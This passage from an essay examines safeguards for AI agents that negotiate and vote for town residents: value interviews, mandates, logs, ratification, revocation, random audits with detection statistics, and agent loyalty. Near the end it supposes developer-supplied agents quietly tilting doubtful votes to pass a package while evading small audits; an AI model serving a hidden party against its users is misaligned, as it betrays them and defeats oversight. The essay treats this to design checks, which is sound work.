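Little of this has been built yet. Edelman and colleagues describe structured models of values as "still mostly theoretical". Klingefjord's *Wise AI* page records a $5,550 grant for work on generating synthetic data and training an open model. The January 2025 version of the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress. On Jim Rutt's podcast, Edelman has also discussed a "super negotiator" project for contracts. But there seems to be no published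 test of an agent that negotiates for real people from a model of their values.

### Problems with recorded reasons

Stating reasons takes attention too. The nurse might need only one 15-minute interview, because her need to sleep by day is relevant to noise, lorries and lighting, and her agent could apply it to every later offer. But interviewing all 20,000 residents for 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, and the interviews would have to happen before the developer's time limit began.

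An interview can also change the views it is supposed to record. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes how preferences may shift when a person notices new properties of the options. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* reports that 71% of participants in the moral graph trial said the process had clarified their thinking. This may well be good for them, but the card then describes what someone thinks after a conversation with a chatbot, and a different chatbot might have led them to different views.

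The method deliberately steers people away from slogans and fixed positions. Edelman and colleagues report that people who wanted ChatGPT to say "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, on reflection, to pay attention to things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Many people who support legal abortion could accept that value too. The agreement is real, but it may leave out what the two sides were arguing about. If an interviewer turned the farmer's "no clay" into "notice whether families can trust their water", almost every resident could endorse the card, including those who would accept the clay.

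Designers also decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of something an interview should leave out, because it is only a means. That makes sense for a chatbot's advice on abortion, but much of the town's contract is about money. An agent that ignored the mechanic's wage or the discount on the nurse's bills would negotiate badly for both. Dietrich and List's model has the opposite problem because it can include anything that motivates a person, even impulses and pressure from a boss. Designers could compromise by recording everything and letting the resident mark what the agent should ignore, though this would take more of her time.

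Finally, an agent has to extrapolate from reasons just as it does from preferences. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI models to judges, who look for the pattern in earlier cases, often find that several rules fit equally well, and then have to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Suppose a company offers to put solar panels on a field and let sheep graze underneath. Ben's recorded votes and his stated reason, that he wants to keep the farmland, fit two readings. If he meant that the land should go on producing food, he might accept the panels, but if he meant that he likes to look at open fields, he would not.

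At least the agent can put this question to Ben in one sentence. Some evidence also suggests that reasons help models to generalise. In a study described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, researchers taught models the reasons behind their values before further training. The average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. But the study tested the models' own conduct, so it is only weak evidence of how well an agent would apply Ben's reasons.

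### Limits, logs and time to object

Some safeguards work even if people disagree about what a value is. A *mandate* states what an agent may do without asking. The nurse could let her agent vote on every clause except noise. The council could forbid the town's agent to accept a clay cover or round-the-clock machinery. This one-sentence rule excludes 295,245 of the packages, and a simple program can enforce it whatever the agent predicts.

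A strict mandate can also rule out good deals. The farmer might accept clay in return for a very large fee, but the agent would have to consult him first, and the offer could lapse in the meantime. On the other hand, if the developer learns that the town's agent may accept any fee above £1 million, it has little reason to offer more.

A *log* records every choice the agent makes, along with the offer, the time and the reasons. The agent should write down its reasons before it acts, because it is easy to find respectable ones afterwards. The nurse couldn't read 288 entries, so her agent might show her only those in which it gave up something she had called important. Caputo points out that a judge's stated reasons guide later decisions. Similarly, if the nurse dismisses her agent, its replacement could learn from the reasons in the log and her corrections to them.

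A *ratification* period gives people time to reject what an agent has accepted before it becomes final. If the council reserved the last 12 of the 48 hours for this, the agents would have 36 hours to negotiate. The nurse could then read the one fixed contract in 25 minutes and reject it, but she couldn't say which package she would prefer.

Ratification brings back the deadline, and because the nurse works twelve-hour shifts, the whole period might fall while she is at work. If the council counts silence as approval, a busy town will approve almost anything. If it requires the support of more than 10,000 residents, a package that nearly everyone likes could fail because too few people answered. The council might hold a vote only if 500 residents object, but then somebody has to read the contract and alert the others. The developer would have to keep its offer open while the town remained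 free to refuse, and might want a better deal in return. Ratification therefore makes most sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as a thirty-year lease.

*Revocation* lets an owner withdraw her agent's authority, completely or for a single clause. It can't undo a final contract, so it protects her best when there is also a ratification period. Revocations could also alert the council to a problem. If 300 residents dismissed their agents on the morning of a new offer, the council would have good reason to pause the talks before anyone had worked out what was wrong.

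### Auditing a sample of decisions

A random audit can find problems that no owner has noticed. Suppose the council draws 60 of the agents' decisions at random, each from a different resident. Each resident spends two minutes saying what they would have decided, so the audit takes two hours of residents' time in total. They should answer before seeing the agent's choice, because some participants in Fell's study changed their minds after reading their agent's answer.

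If all 60 decisions match, the agents may still make mistakes. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 60 matches in a row is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The council can therefore say with 95% confidence that the agents are wrong in less than about 5% of decisions. A single mismatch would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

| Decisions checked, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Residents' time | Chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions |
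|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 2 hours | 6% |
| 299 | 1% | 10 hours | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours | 95% |

An error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions would happen about 20 times in a vote of 20,000 agents. This matters little if the result is the wrong street lighting, but an audit of 60 decisions offers very little protection against an error that votes away a family's water supply. The council could also require someone to check every decision on the clean-up clause for households with a well. It should take the list of wells from its own files, since an agent that is confident but wrong won't report any doubt.

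The audit also shows only how well the agents do on average. To check her own agent to the same standard, the nurse would have to review 60 of its decisions, which would take longer than the ninety minutes she has. And finding errors doesn't make anyone accountable unless there are consequences. The council could decide in advance that if the error rate is too high, the agents can no longer accept anything without asking and the company that supplied them pays a penalty.

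### Whom the agent works for

Agents can also fail their users by serving someone else's interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) contrasts *platform agents*, which serve a platform company, with *agent advocates*, which serve their users. It argues that platform agents would lead to harmful surveillance, while advocates could defend users against it, make it easier for them to leave a platform, and coordinate on their behalf. Advocates could also save users some mental effort, for instance by deciding whether an article is worth its price.

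Suppose the developer gives every resident a free agent that predicts preferences very well but settles doubtful cases in the developer's favour. If 10,000 residents vote by agent and 5,200 of them oppose the package, the agents need to change only 250 opponents' votes for it to pass by 5,050 to 4,950. They would be right about 97.5% of residents, and an audit of 60 decisions would have a 22% chance of finding no errors. An audit of 1,000 decisions would find about 25 errors. If all of those errors favoured the developer, the council would know that something was wrong, but the audit would have taken more than 33 hours of residents' time.

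It would be safer if the developer did not help supply the agents. The council could pay for them and let each resident choose the supplier, although the council may also want a particular result. Residents should be able to take their records with them when they switch, or they will be reluctant to leave an agent that knows them well. If a record contains sensitive reasons, an auditor could confirm them privately with the resident without publishing them.

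The nurse's agent has only one client, so it is at least clear whose side it should be on. A single agent that bargains for the whole town has 20,000 clients, and being loyal to all of them doesn't settle whether it should risk the farmer's well for a discount on everyone else's bills. If the council makes that decision and writes it into the agent's mandate, council members remain accountable for it.
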